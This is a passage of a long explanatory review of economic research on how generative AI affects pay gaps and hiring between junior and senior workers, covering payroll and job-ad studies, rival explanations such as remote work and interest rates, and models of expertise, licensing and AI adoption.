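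For people who stayed in their jobs, the two studies' results are closer than their headline findings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that these workers' real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed occupations, though the gap was not especially large for young workers. A small relative decline would fit both that result and the official data without the extra weighting. The studies disagree mainly about new offers, where one finds pay declines of around 10 percent and the other finds almost none.

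Another study of job postings agrees with the payroll data. According to *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026), firms more exposed to AI agents advertised fewer jobs after Anthropic released a new version of Claude Code in September 2025, but their advertised wages grew faster than those at other firms. If those firms mainly cut junior vacancies, the average advertised wage would rise even if no individual job paid more.

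### What comparisons of exposure cannot show

Apart from the Danish study, all of these studies compare more exposed jobs, firms or places with less exposed ones. Such comparisons measure differences between the groups but not overall pay levels. If pay rises 1 percent in exposed occupations and 4 percent elsewhere, the estimated difference is 3 percentage points. It is also 3 points if pay falls 3 percent in exposed occupations and stays flat elsewhere, though workers are much worse off in that case.

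AI can also affect the comparison group. If analysts who can't find work become office managers, they may push down pay in that job too, and the measured gap between the two occupations will understate the harm. Humlum and Vestergaard call this the "missing intercept" problem. Their own comparison of users and non-users has the same problem, although almost all the non-users they surveyed said chatbots had not affected their pay.

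An occupation gets a high exposure score if AI could do or speed up its tasks, even if no employer uses AI for them. Many scores also don't distinguish automation from augmentation or simplification. Exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, so other factors that affected office work after 2022, such as higher interest rates or changes in remote work, can look like effects of AI. Azar and colleagues and Brynjolfsson and colleagues test some of these alternative explanations, but neither team can rule them all out.

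Finally, none of these studies measures individual job performance. They group workers by seniority, schooling, experience or use of AI, whereas many of the experiments grouped them by performance. To test directly whether narrower productivity gaps lead to narrower pay gaps, researchers would need to track the wages of strong and weak performers in the same job before and after their employer introduced AI. An employer could provide this data by linking its performance records to its payroll.

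## Hiring: whether beginners still get in

Novices gained most in many of the experiments, but the participants already had a job or a task to do. A tool can't raise the pay of beginners whom nobody hires, and measures of the wage gap within an occupation leave them out. Suppose an accounting firm pays its senior staff $40 an hour and takes on ten graduates a year at $20. AI makes beginners more useful, so the firm raises their pay to $22 but hires only six. The other four find shop work at $14. Within the firm, the ratio of senior to beginner pay falls from 2.0 to 1.8. If we count all ten graduates, who now average $18.80, the ratio rises to 2.1.

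### Young workers in exposed jobs

The American payroll records show little change in base pay but a large change in who has a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). In July 2025 the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The records also show no sign of mass job loss, since total employment in the sample grew about 6 percent and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4 percent.

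The shortfall comes from fewer hires. Departures, whether workers quit or lost their jobs, fell at least as much among young workers in exposed jobs as among those in the least exposed jobs. The argument that the experimental results point to smaller wage gaps assumes that employers will hire weaker workers as well as keep them, and in these data employers are hiring fewer beginners.

The decline is also specific to one way of using AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether people hand over a task or work through it with the model. Where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for 22- to 25-year-olds and 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, with almost no difference for people over 40. Collaborative use was not linked to lower employment growth among young people, and it was linked to slightly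 faster growth for workers in their forties. The data on AI use come from Claude's users, who may not use AI the way employers do.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. Establishing a cause is difficult partly because employment in the exposed occupations was already following a different trend before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of the fall, complete by late 2022, only reversed the pandemic boom, but the remaining 17 came afterwards.

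Differences in education are a bigger problem. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 points, but it shrinks to 9 when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. In a second sample of firms, it shrinks from 19 points to 6, and a gap of 6 could be due to chance. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller gaps are better estimates of AI's effect. But if AI replaces the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, adjusting for education removes part of that effect.

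The payroll sample also leaves out new firms, so some young people may have found similar work at employers it doesn't cover. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 2 points from 2022 to 2024, which is within the survey's margin of error, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration. So the decline in office industries looks real, but 19 percent is probably too high for the economy as a whole.

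### Firms that adopt AI

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) looked for firms that had begun to use AI instead of comparing occupations. They searched almost 200 million job ads for jobs that involved building generative AI into the firm's own work, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had placed at least one such ad. That gave them 10,433 adopters among about 281,000 American firms. They then followed each firm's staff through LinkedIn profiles.

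From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms. Within the next six quarters, it fell by about 9 percent at adopters relative to the others. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to do so. The junior decline again came from reduced hiring. Adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter than they would have if their hiring had moved in line with other firms', a large drop from an average of roughly 15. Departures also fell, by 1.1 a quarter.

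Firms can need fewer juniors even when AI helps juniors more than seniors. A law firm might have ten juniors who spend half their time reviewing documents and half writing memos. If AI takes over the reviewing and doubles their writing speed, the firm can do the same work with two and a half juniors. It will keep all ten only if it wins many more clients or gives juniors some of the work that seniors used to do.

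Hosseini and Lichtinger checked whether employers were moving work down to juniors in this way. They used a language model to match about 355,000 job ads to a standard list of tasks. At adopting firms, tasks that AI can do became rarer in ads for junior jobs, though this result is borderline significant. Tasks that seniors had mostly done did not become more common in junior ads. Employers could still open skilled jobs to less qualified people in other ways, but there was no sign of it in these ads.

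Junior employment started to fall in early 2023, before most of the firms that adopted AI had advertised their first AI job, so the fall is harder to explain by AI doing juniors' work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon, because leaving a post empty is cheaper than firing someone later. If those firms expected too much of AI, the hiring might come back.

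Hosseini and Lichtinger track junior employment at firms from the date of each firm's first job ad for AI staff. It begins to fall about two quarters after the ad and is 8 percent lower after eight quarters. This timing makes a shock that hit all firms at once a less likely cause. But firms choose when to adopt AI, and a reorganisation might lead a company both to hire AI staff and to cut its graduate intake.

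*Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard also find early-career employment declining in Denmark, but that firms adopting AI there mostly reorganise tasks internally and don't cut headcount. This suggests that something other than AI adoption is driving the decline. The American and Danish results may differ because recruiting specialists to rebuild a firm's work around AI is a more drastic change than having staff use chatbots.

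### Remote work

The strongest rival explanation is working from home. It makes beginners harder to supervise, and they learn less when they can't watch colleagues or ask quick questions. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) cites research in which software engineers received 18 percent more feedback when they sat near their co-workers. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the jobs AI can help with. When occupations are ranked on each of these two traits, the correlation between the rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical.

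Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million hires and 407 million job ads in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They compared occupations two standard deviations apart in exposure to AI or remote work. For remote work, that is about the gap between carpenters and financial analysts. When each factor is tested alone, a difference of that size predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. When both are in the same regression, the remote-work effect remains, while the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

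When two measures are this closely related, a regression can attribute the effect to whichever one is measured more accurately. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that the AI measure would have to be implausibly inaccurate for this to explain their result. They also found that firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted their hiring away from juniors, compared with firms that had a similar mix of occupations.

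Brynjolfsson and colleagues get a different answer from payroll data. When they adjust for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, their 18-point gap shrinks only to 15 points. The gap also appears in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they copy Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they can, AI exposure still predicts a falling share of juniors among new hires. The results may conflict partly because Lambert and Schindler define juniors by job level, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age.

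It is still unclear how much of the fall in young people's employment is due to remote work and how much to AI. Remote work probably contributed, but it doesn't explain why employment fell most in jobs where people hand whole tasks to AI. The two causes may also be connected, because firms that went remote were later more likely to adopt AI. The difference matters for beginners because employers can learn to supervise people remotely or bring juniors into the office, but a firm whose software does the junior work has less reason to hire juniors.

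### Interest rates and a slow job market

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher borrowing costs make firms hire less. Two economists at Google, which sells AI, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that this timing counts against AI as the cause of weaker hiring (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026).

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that interest rates affect overall employment but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. Their later payroll data support this. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to be less exposed to AI, and adjusting for that sensitivity leaves the 18-point gap unchanged. The gap also kept widening after rates started to fall. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from before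 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of high rates on office work.

Hosseini and Lichtinger tested whether the AI adopters in their sample were unusually sensitive to interest rates. The adopters had not cut junior jobs more than other firms after earlier surprise rate increases, between 2015 and 2021.

Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo blames a "low-hire, low-fire" job market, according to Fortune (2026). When companies neither hire nor fire much, workers tend to keep their jobs, which leaves few openings for people looking for a first one. This explanation fits the fall in both hiring and departures since 2022. It does not by itself explain why young people's employment grew in occupations less exposed to AI over the same period.

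### How juniors pay for their training

If AI is causing even part of the decline, it may also reduce the number of experts later. Firms are reluctant to pay for general training because a rival can hire the worker afterward. Beginners usually can't pay for it either, and a promise to pay later is hard to enforce, so they offer their work in exchange. Luis Garicano notes in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that a law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. The associate learns the trade while doing it. When AI reviews the contracts, the associate has less to offer in exchange for training.

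Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when the exchange survives. AI raises the floor, meaning the amount a junior must know before being more useful than the software. It can also raise the ceiling, meaning what a fully trained person can produce with AI's help. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species* (2026), training is sure to remain at least as profitable as before AI if the ceiling is more than about 2.72 times the floor (the constant e). If AI alone does legal work worth $50 an hour and a trained lawyer using it produces $200, the ratio is 4, and firms will still want trainees. If a better model raises these figures to $100 and $240, everyone is more productive, but the ratio falls to 2.4 and training is no longer sure to be as profitable as it was before AI.

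Expertise can suffer even if every beginner finds a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents a model in which beginners acquire the skill of the expert they work for. Suppose the best law partner in a city used to train ten associates and, with AI, needs only five. The other five join weaker firms. Output rises immediately because AI does the routine work faster and the weaker firms get staff they could not attract before. But the next generation has five lawyers trained by the best partner instead of ten, and those five will train fewer people in turn. The result reverses if AI saves the partner enough supervision time for her to take on more cases and more associates. There is little direct evidence on where displaced beginners go. Ide cites only anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to recruit them.

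### Why young people may choose other careers

Beginners can also respond by not entering the field. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, model a profession in which people must do junior work before they can do senior work. In the long run, pay for the two kinds of work is:

junior pay = χ or 1 − α, whichever is smaller

senior pay = α × ((1 − α) ÷ junior pay)^((1 − α)/α)

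Here α is the share of output that goes to senior work, and χ is the cost of having a machine do one unit of junior work. If α is 0.6 and machines are too expensive to use, junior pay is 0.40 and senior pay is 0.60, so seniors earn 1.5 times as much as juniors. If χ falls to 0.30, junior pay falls to 0.30 because no firm will pay a person more than the machine costs. Senior pay rises to 0.73 because each senior now has more junior work to build on, and seniors then earn 2.4 times as much as juniors.

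People choosing a career expect lower pay at first and higher pay later. Many can't or don't want to wait, so fewer enter. In programming, students would turn away from computer science even while experienced developers do well. If AI is only slightly cheaper than a junior worker, the loss of future experts outweighs the savings and the economy's output falls. If AI is much cheaper, output rises and everyone is better off.

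Asriyan and colleagues find that American industries where robots and software mainly automated junior tasks later lost more employment than industries where those technologies automated senior tasks. That evidence comes from technology older than generative AI. The model also assumes that anyone willing to accept the lower junior wage gets a job, whereas in the payroll data hiring fell and starting pay changed little. Students may simply be avoiding a field where they don't expect to find work.

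### The gap now and in ten years

For now, the effect on beginners depends on whether they are hired. Beginners who find work may learn faster with AI and keep their jobs, although some evidence suggests that starting pay has fallen most at junior level. Those who aren't hired are not counted in the occupation's wage gap. Workers who are already senior lose little, and in Asriyan and colleagues' model they clearly gain, because they trained under the old terms and receive the new, higher pay.

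A cut in junior hiring would be slow to cause a shortage of experts. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, 5 percent of whom leave each year, and 50 people a year replace them after five years as juniors. If employers cut junior hiring by a fifth, the number of experts would stay the same for five years, because the replacements are already in training. After that, only 40 would arrive each year. Ten years after the cut, there would still be about 955 experts, although the number would keep falling towards 800. If σ is 2 in the race model, this 4.5 percent fall in supply would raise experts' relative pay by only about 2 percent, with most of the effect on pay still to come.

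The shortage might also correct itself. In Friebel and colleagues' model, AI makes workers more productive, and firms respond by freezing junior hiring because their existing seniors can do more of the work. Several years later, the firms run short of seniors and hire a wave of juniors. The people who tried to start during the freeze become a "lost cohort", while those a few years younger find plenty of openings. Even if the average pay gap between juniors and seniors returns to normal, a lasting gap could remain between people born a few years apart.

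Friebel and colleagues expect the pay gap between juniors and seniors to widen if AI mainly makes seniors more productive, and to narrow if it mainly makes juniors more productive. In their model, if AI mainly helps juniors learn faster, firms permanently need fewer juniors for each senior. The customer support study found that AI helped new agents learn much faster. In a version of the model where skills are partly specific to the firm, faster learning also narrows the pay gap, but there would still be fewer jobs for beginners.

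All these forecasts assume that firms will still need human experts in ten years. If AI can also do senior work, having fewer experts will not create a shortage, and beginners who were hired may have little advantage over those who were not.

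## When AI lowers the expertise a job requires

Most of the experiments compare people who already do the same work. AI could also change wage gaps by letting people into better-paid jobs that they could not do before. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), David Autor argued that AI could let more people with relevant training make high-stakes decisions that only elite experts such as doctors and lawyers make now. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) gives two examples: a nurse practitioner could do parts of a diagnosis that used to require a physician, and a paralegal could produce documents that used to require an attorney.

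If AI lowers the expertise a job requires, pay gaps between occupations could narrow, because nurses and paralegals would do more valuable work while physicians and attorneys would face more competition.

### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Autor has since refined the idea with his MIT colleague Neil Thompson. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that automation can raise or lower a job's pay, depending on which tasks it removes. If software takes over the easy tasks, pay rises because the remaining work is harder and fewer people qualify for it. Pay falls if software takes over the expert tasks, since more people can then do the job.

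Expertise has to be scarce as well as useful to raise pay. In lecture slides, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare crossing guards, whose median pay is $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn $137,380. Both jobs prevent collisions, but most adults could quickly learn to be a crossing guard.

Their historical example is two clerical jobs that computers changed after 1980. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping tasks and kept the problem-solving, which takes more training. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications. They kept counting, weighing and stocking, which require little training.

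| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, hourly pay after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Accounting clerks, number employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Inventory clerks, hourly pay after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |
| Inventory clerks, number employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |

Inventory clerks earned 9 percent more than accounting clerks in 1980. By 2018, accounting clerks earned 46 percent more than inventory clerks.

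The same pattern holds across 303 American occupations. Autor and Thompson scored the expertise of each task from the words in its official description, since rare words that belong to one field, such as plumbing or ornithology, tend to signal specialised work. They compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. When a job's expertise requirements fell, its pay fell relative to other occupations and its employment grew, and the opposite happened when the requirements rose.

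Another possible explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks is that firms ran out of extra bookkeeping to give them, since each clerk could do much more with a computer. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this possibility, though their model rules it out by assumption.

Making a job easier doesn't necessarily narrow wage gaps, either. Inventory clerks weren't especially well paid in 1980, and their wages fell behind when their job became easier. Autor's hope depends on AI lowering the expertise required in well-paid jobs.

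### Job ads since ChatGPT

Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey looked for the same pattern in hundreds of millions of job ads from 39 countries, posted before and after ChatGPT's release. Ads fell by an average of 6.1 percent in occupations where AI could automate many tasks, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Wages rose where AI could take over the less skilled parts of a job, such as a human resources specialist's paperwork.

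The result is less clear for jobs where AI could take over the expert parts. King's College London reports that wages fell, and gives junior software engineers as an example. Hosseini and Lichtinger, describing the same study, write only that this kind of automation did not raise advertised wages. Either version fits Autor and Thompson's theory better than the idea that all AI exposure affects pay in the same way.

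The wording of American job ads has changed too. Althoff and Reichardt used language models to rate how much AI could simplify each occupation, and scored job ads for expertise, again by counting specialised words. Before 2022, expertise scores followed the same trend in more and less simplifiable occupations. By early 2026, the score for an occupation that was one standard deviation more simplifiable had fallen by 0.4 standard deviations relative to others. AI is a plausible cause, but technology firms also cut hiring in these years, which could have changed the mix of jobs advertised within an occupation.

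Hosseini and Lichtinger also cite a study by de Souza of Brazilian software records. It found that AI in production settings increased employment of young and low-skilled workers by letting them do complex tasks that used to require expertise. American payroll data show the opposite for young people in jobs exposed to AI.

### A model in which wage gaps shrink

Job ads cover only the first few years of generative AI. To estimate what happens once workers have had time to change occupations, economists build models of the whole labour market. Althoff and Reichardt published one in June 2026, and Hosseini and Lichtinger published another in April. Both use language models' ratings of about 19,000 tasks from the O*NET database, and in both papers, AI lowers the skill that many tasks require. One paper predicts that wage inequality will fall, and the other predicts that it will rise.

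Althoff and Reichardt describe each worker by five skills: manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal. A worker's wage in an occupation is:

wage = p × Γ^(1/(1 − ρ)) × [sum over remaining tasks of θ × (γ × f)^(ρ − 1)]^(1/(ρ − 1))

Here p is the price of what the occupation produces, and Γ is the share of its revenue that goes to workers rather than AI. The sum covers the tasks people still do. Each task has a weight θ for its importance, a general level of human productivity γ, and a factor f for how well this worker's skills suit it. ρ measures how easily one task can make up for another. Althoff and Reichardt set it at 0.49, which means that being slow at one task lowers productivity in the whole job. Augmentation raises γ, automation removes tasks from the sum and lowers Γ, and simplification raises f for workers who lack the required skill.

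Skill requirements run from 1 to 7, and the penalty for falling short grows with the square of the shortfall. In the moderate scenario, the most common effect of AI is to lower a requirement by one point. The table shows what this does for workers who fall short in a single skill:

| Points below the requirement | Productivity before | Productivity after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | none |
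| 1 | 96% | 100% | 4% |
| 2 | 84% | 96% | 14% |
| 3 | 67% | 84% | 25% |

When AI lowers the expertise a job requires, workers furthest below the old requirement gain the most, while those who already met it gain nothing. More skilled workers are still better at every task for other reasons, and lowering the requirement does not change that advantage.

Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979 and includes their aptitude scores, jobs and wages. They compared the labour market without AI with one that has fully adjusted to it. The 90–10 ratio falls by 13 percent if AI progress is slow, 24 percent if it is moderate and 33 percent if it is rapid. The American ratio was about 4.4 in 2025, so a 24 percent fall would bring it to 3.3, a little below its 1979 level.

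In the moderate scenario, average wages also rise by 28 percent, though wages at the very top barely change. Nearly all of the average increase comes from augmentation and automation, but simplification accounts for the narrowing of wage gaps. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly.

In this model, simplification alone would lower average wages by about 3 percent, because people learn by doing tasks slightly beyond their current ability. When tasks get easier, people learn less, and average skill falls in all five categories.

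Engineering and science jobs attract the most newcomers in this model and have the largest drop in average wages, partly because the newcomers are less skilled than the people already there.

### A model in which wage gaps grow

Hosseini and Lichtinger measure expertise on a single scale, as the months of training a job requires. They asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to rate the expertise each task requires with and without AI help. With AI help, the share of tasks rated as needing high expertise, the fourth of five levels, fell from 30 to 8 percent. Once they also removed the tasks AI could do alone, the average occupation's training requirement fell from 9.6 to 6.8 months.

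In their model, this opens occupations to newcomers, while AI also makes the people in them more productive. They call the contest between these effects a race between productivity and scarcity. For a single occupation, in slightly simplified form:

wage change ≈ ((σ − 1) × G − N) ÷ (σ + ε)

G is the share of working time that AI saves, and N is the number of newcomers as a share of current staff. The elasticity σ measures how readily customers buy more from an occupation when its work becomes cheaper relative to other occupations' work, and ε measures how strongly the number of people in the job responds to its pay. Hosseini and Lichtinger set σ at 5. Here are three invented jobs, with ε at 3:

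| | Time saved (G) | Newcomers (N) | Wage change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-expertise job | 2% | −10% | +2% |
| Upper-middle job | 20% | 40% | +5% |
| Top-expertise job | 25% | 4% | +12% |

AI helps little in the low-expertise job, but pay there rises because some workers leave for better jobs. In the upper-middle job, newcomers cancel half of the pay gain from higher productivity. The top job has the largest productivity gain and hardly any newcomers.

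These numbers follow the pattern in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data. The time AI saves rises with the expertise a job requires across almost the whole range. The share of the workforce that newly qualifies for a job also rises at first, but drops sharply above roughly the 90th percentile of expertise. Few people are close to having enough training for the most demanding jobs, so even a large cut in the requirement makes few more people qualified.

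AI can automate about 30 percent of the tasks of both university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers, but with opposite effects on the expertise each job requires. The teaching assistants' automatable tasks include grading and preparing course material, which are among their more expert tasks. When AI takes these over, almost 30 percent of the workforce newly qualifies for the job. The engineers' automatable tasks are mostly documentation and record-keeping, so the remaining work is harder on average and almost nobody new qualifies.

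Hosseini and Lichtinger solved the full model with each effect alone and then with both. Converted from logarithms, their results for the 90–10 ratio are:

| | Change in 90–10 ratio |
|---|---|
| Lower entry barriers only | −9% |
| Higher productivity only | +22% |
| Both | +9% |

Inequality still rose when the analysis used a different measure of workers' expertise and when it allowed for people liking some jobs more than others. Across all versions, the variance of log wages, another gauge of how spread out pay is, rose by 3 to 15 percent.

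### Why the models disagree

Both models imply that lower skill requirements narrow wage gaps. They disagree mainly about whether higher productivity at the top widens them by more.

Pay depends on how much more customers buy when the work gets cheaper, as it did for the translators whose tool doubled their speed. Hosseini and Lichtinger assume that customers buy far more, setting σ at 5. Althoff and Reichardt use 1.57, the midpoint of two published estimates. With σ at 1.57 and everything else unchanged, pay in the three invented jobs rises 2 percent at the bottom, falls 6 percent in the upper middle and rises 2 percent at the top, so the gap between top and bottom no longer widens.

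Changing σ alone may be enough to reverse the direction of Hosseini and Lichtinger's result. Under their model and estimates, pay rises more steeply with expertise after AI arrives only if σ is above about 4.7. Total inequality also depends on how many people work in each job, so it could still rise if σ were somewhat below that. But they justify their value of 5 only as a standard one, and the lower figure has better support.

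The models also treat underqualified workers differently. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's main model, people either meet a job's requirement or cannot do the job at all, so a small cut in the requirement helps only those just below it. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, anyone can do any job, but people who lack the skills do it badly, and simplifying a job helps the least qualified most. A strict cutoff seems more realistic for surgery, and a gradual penalty for marketing or programming. The choice between them matters most at the top of the pay scale, where few people are close to qualifying.

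If expertise is a single scale, a worker who qualifies for a demanding job also qualifies for every easier one. With five separate skills, a good mechanic may be poor at drafting contracts, and AI can reduce the value of one skill more than another. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, verbal skill loses the most value and manual and mathematical skills lose the least. Their model also lets people in the same occupation earn different amounts, whereas Hosseini and Lichtinger give everyone in an occupation the same wage. Hosseini and Lichtinger's model therefore leaves out the narrowing within occupations that the experiments suggest, and its 9 percent rise is not directly comparable with Althoff and Reichardt's 24 percent fall.

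Hosseini and Lichtinger's main results also leave out firms replacing workers with AI. When they add this in an appendix, the effect on wage inequality depends heavily on how cheap AI is and how easily it can replace people. In three illustrative cases, the effect of automation alone ranges from a 38 percent fall in the variance of log wages to a 7 percent rise.

A third model, by Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle, finds that AI narrows the gap slightly, without relying on easier entry to expert jobs. RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* reports that language models raise average real income by 8.7 percent in this model, and by about 9.3 percent for people who did not finish high school. Much of the work that AI can do is fairly well paid, while many manual workers benefit from higher productivity elsewhere. But the result depends on people moving easily between occupations. If they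 can't, the losses fall more heavily on workers in jobs exposed to AI.

All three models rely on rough estimates of what AI can do. Carpena and Galle start from productivity gains among consultants and scale them to other jobs according to each job's exposure to AI. The other two use ratings by language models, which are easier to check for today's jobs than for jobs done with AI. Althoff and Reichardt asked two economists to rate the skills that an economist's tasks require. The language models' average ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the economists' average, slightly higher than the 0.66 between the two economists. When the same tasks were rated as if done with AI, the correlation was 0.68. This gives some support to the ratings of which tasks AI simplifies most, at least in one occupation. But the economists were also guessing about AI's effects, and a correlation doesn't show whether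 the ratings are right about how much easier the tasks become, which both economic models depend on.

Hosseini and Lichtinger compared their ratings with records of how people use Claude. People were more likely to hand Claude tasks that GPT-5.2 had rated as automatable, and more likely to ask for explanations on tasks rated as simplifiable. The correlations are weak, and Hosseini and Lichtinger advise caution about the ratings of work with AI. Those ratings also assume the abilities of models from December 2025, and newer models are more capable.

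Both models also assume competitive labour markets, in which pay follows the value of what people produce. Evidence on wages since 2022 gives reasons to doubt that assumption, especially for junior staff.

### Licences and degrees

Licensing rules can keep workers out of a job even after AI makes its tasks easier. American doctors, lawyers and public school teachers need a licence, so a paralegal who uses AI to draft excellent contracts still can't practise law. Some states also require nurse practitioners to work under an agreement with a physician, however good their diagnoses are.

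A strict licence keeps N at zero in the wage formula, so licensed professionals would keep the productivity gain without facing new competition. Pay in the upper-middle job above would rise by 10 percent instead of 5. With the lower σ of 1.57, it would rise by about 2.5 percent instead of falling by 6. Newcomers might instead crowd into well-paid jobs that need no licence, such as programming and marketing, and hold down pay there. AI could therefore open a pay gap between licensed and unlicensed professionals who used to earn similar amounts.

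Neither model handles this well. Althoff and Reichardt give every change of occupation the same fixed cost, equivalent to losing 29 percent of one's wage, and any other barrier comes from differences in skill. Their model therefore includes no extra legal barrier to becoming a lawyer.

Hosseini and Lichtinger come closer in a second version of their model, which follows workers over time as they retrain. The cost of changing occupation is:

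cost = (difficulty of leaving the old job + difficulty of entering the new one) × retraining time

They estimate the two difficulties from how often Americans move between occupations, so the difficulty of entering law includes the effect of licensing. AI then cuts the average retraining time from 1.15 years to 0.89. Inequality between occupations falls by about 9 percent in the long run, with half of the fall in the first five years. Inequality falls because this version leaves out productivity gains.

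In the forecast, employment in the group that includes lawyers and judges rises by 136 percent and its pay falls by 17 percent. But the formula multiplies the difficulty of entry by retraining time, so when AI shortens retraining, the barrier created by licensing shrinks in proportion. In reality, a state that requires a three-year law degree will not accept a shorter one just because students can learn faster. The forecast for lawyers is best read as what could happen if licensing rules adapted to AI.

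In radiology, the effects of AI are hard to separate from those of licensing. Althoff and Reichardt note that about two thirds of American radiology departments use AI. Between 2016 and 2024, employment grew 23 percent for radiologists and 10 percent for all occupations. Radiologists' wages grew 30 percent, compared with 37 percent for all occupations. We would expect faster hiring and slower wage growth if AI had reduced the expertise the job requires. But radiologists still need a medical degree and years of specialist training, so AI can't have opened the job to people without those qualifications. Hospitals may have hired more radiologists because they needed more scans read.

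Degree requirements can have a similar effect, even when no law imposes them. In the Argentine trial, AI closed most of the gap between more and less educated people on a business problem. But an employer who rejects applicants without a degree won't find out how well they can work with AI.

Some of these barriers still serve a purpose. Patients and clients often can't tell whether advice is wrong, so someone else has to notice the AI's mistakes. If licensing exams test the ability to catch them, dropping the exams could let in people who do worse work with AI than the old experts did without it. The case for the exams is weaker if they mostly test knowledge that AI now supplies. Professions also have an interest in keeping the barriers.

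### Who uses AI

People can't benefit from AI simplifying their tasks if they don't use it. Althoff and Reichardt assume in their main results that everyone uses it, but in American survey data from 2024, people with more education used generative AI more, even within the same occupation.

To allow for this, they add a cost of adoption, which covers time, training and reorganisation. They estimate it from the survey, using education as a stand-in for ability to learn. The cost is 28 percent of a worker's output for the quarter of workers who learn most slowly, and 22 percent for those who learn fastest. An employer therefore adopts AI for a slow learner only if it raises that worker's output by at least 39 percent after paying for the AI, compared with 28 percent for a fast learner.

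With these costs, the 90–10 ratio falls by 15 percent instead of 24 percent in the moderate scenario. Slow learners often gain enough from simplification to justify the higher cost. But the average wage gain falls from 28 percent to 0.3 percent, so gains for some workers would have to come with losses for others.

These costs are probably too high for the long run. The model treats them as permanent, although much of the effort of adopting a tool comes at the start. It also counts as a cost anything that keeps people from using AI, such as a manager's failure to buy the software. A company can remove that obstacle by giving everyone the tool, as the employers in many trials did.

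Low education can reduce AI use, while low performance within a job can increase it. Alibaba's weakest support agents used their AI assistant about twice as often as the strongest did, and newcomers to GitHub used AI for more of their code than experienced programmers did. Unequal adoption may therefore preserve pay gaps between workers with different levels of education more than gaps between strong and weak performers in the same job.

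## When AI works on its own: the case for rising returns to top expertise

In most of the experiments where the weakest workers gained most, the AI made suggestions and a person decided what to do with them. Newer systems can finish whole pieces of work, so they may compete with the people earlier tools helped. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models in detail how that change could raise the rewards to top expertise.

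### Firms as hierarchies of knowledge

The model builds on earlier work by Luis Garicano. People in offices work on problems whose difficulty they can't see in advance. For example, a junior lawyer drafting a contract gets stuck on a clause and asks a partner. The firm gives routine work to less knowledgeable people, called workers, and keeps more knowledgeable people, called solvers, for the exceptions.

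A person's knowledge, z, is the share of problems they can solve alone. Each request for help takes a fraction h of a solver's day, even if the solver turns out not to know the answer. The number of workers one solver can support, known as the span of control, is:

n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

If h is one half and workers can solve 60 percent of problems, they ask for help with the other 40 percent, and one solver can support five workers. Workers who know more ask for help less often, so each solver can support a larger team.

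Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same knowledge. In one version, the AI can only advise workers by answering their questions. In the other, it is autonomous, so it can also take on problems itself and pass the hard ones up to a person. In the model, computing power is plentiful compared with human time, and everyone finds work.

### What advice and autonomy do to pay

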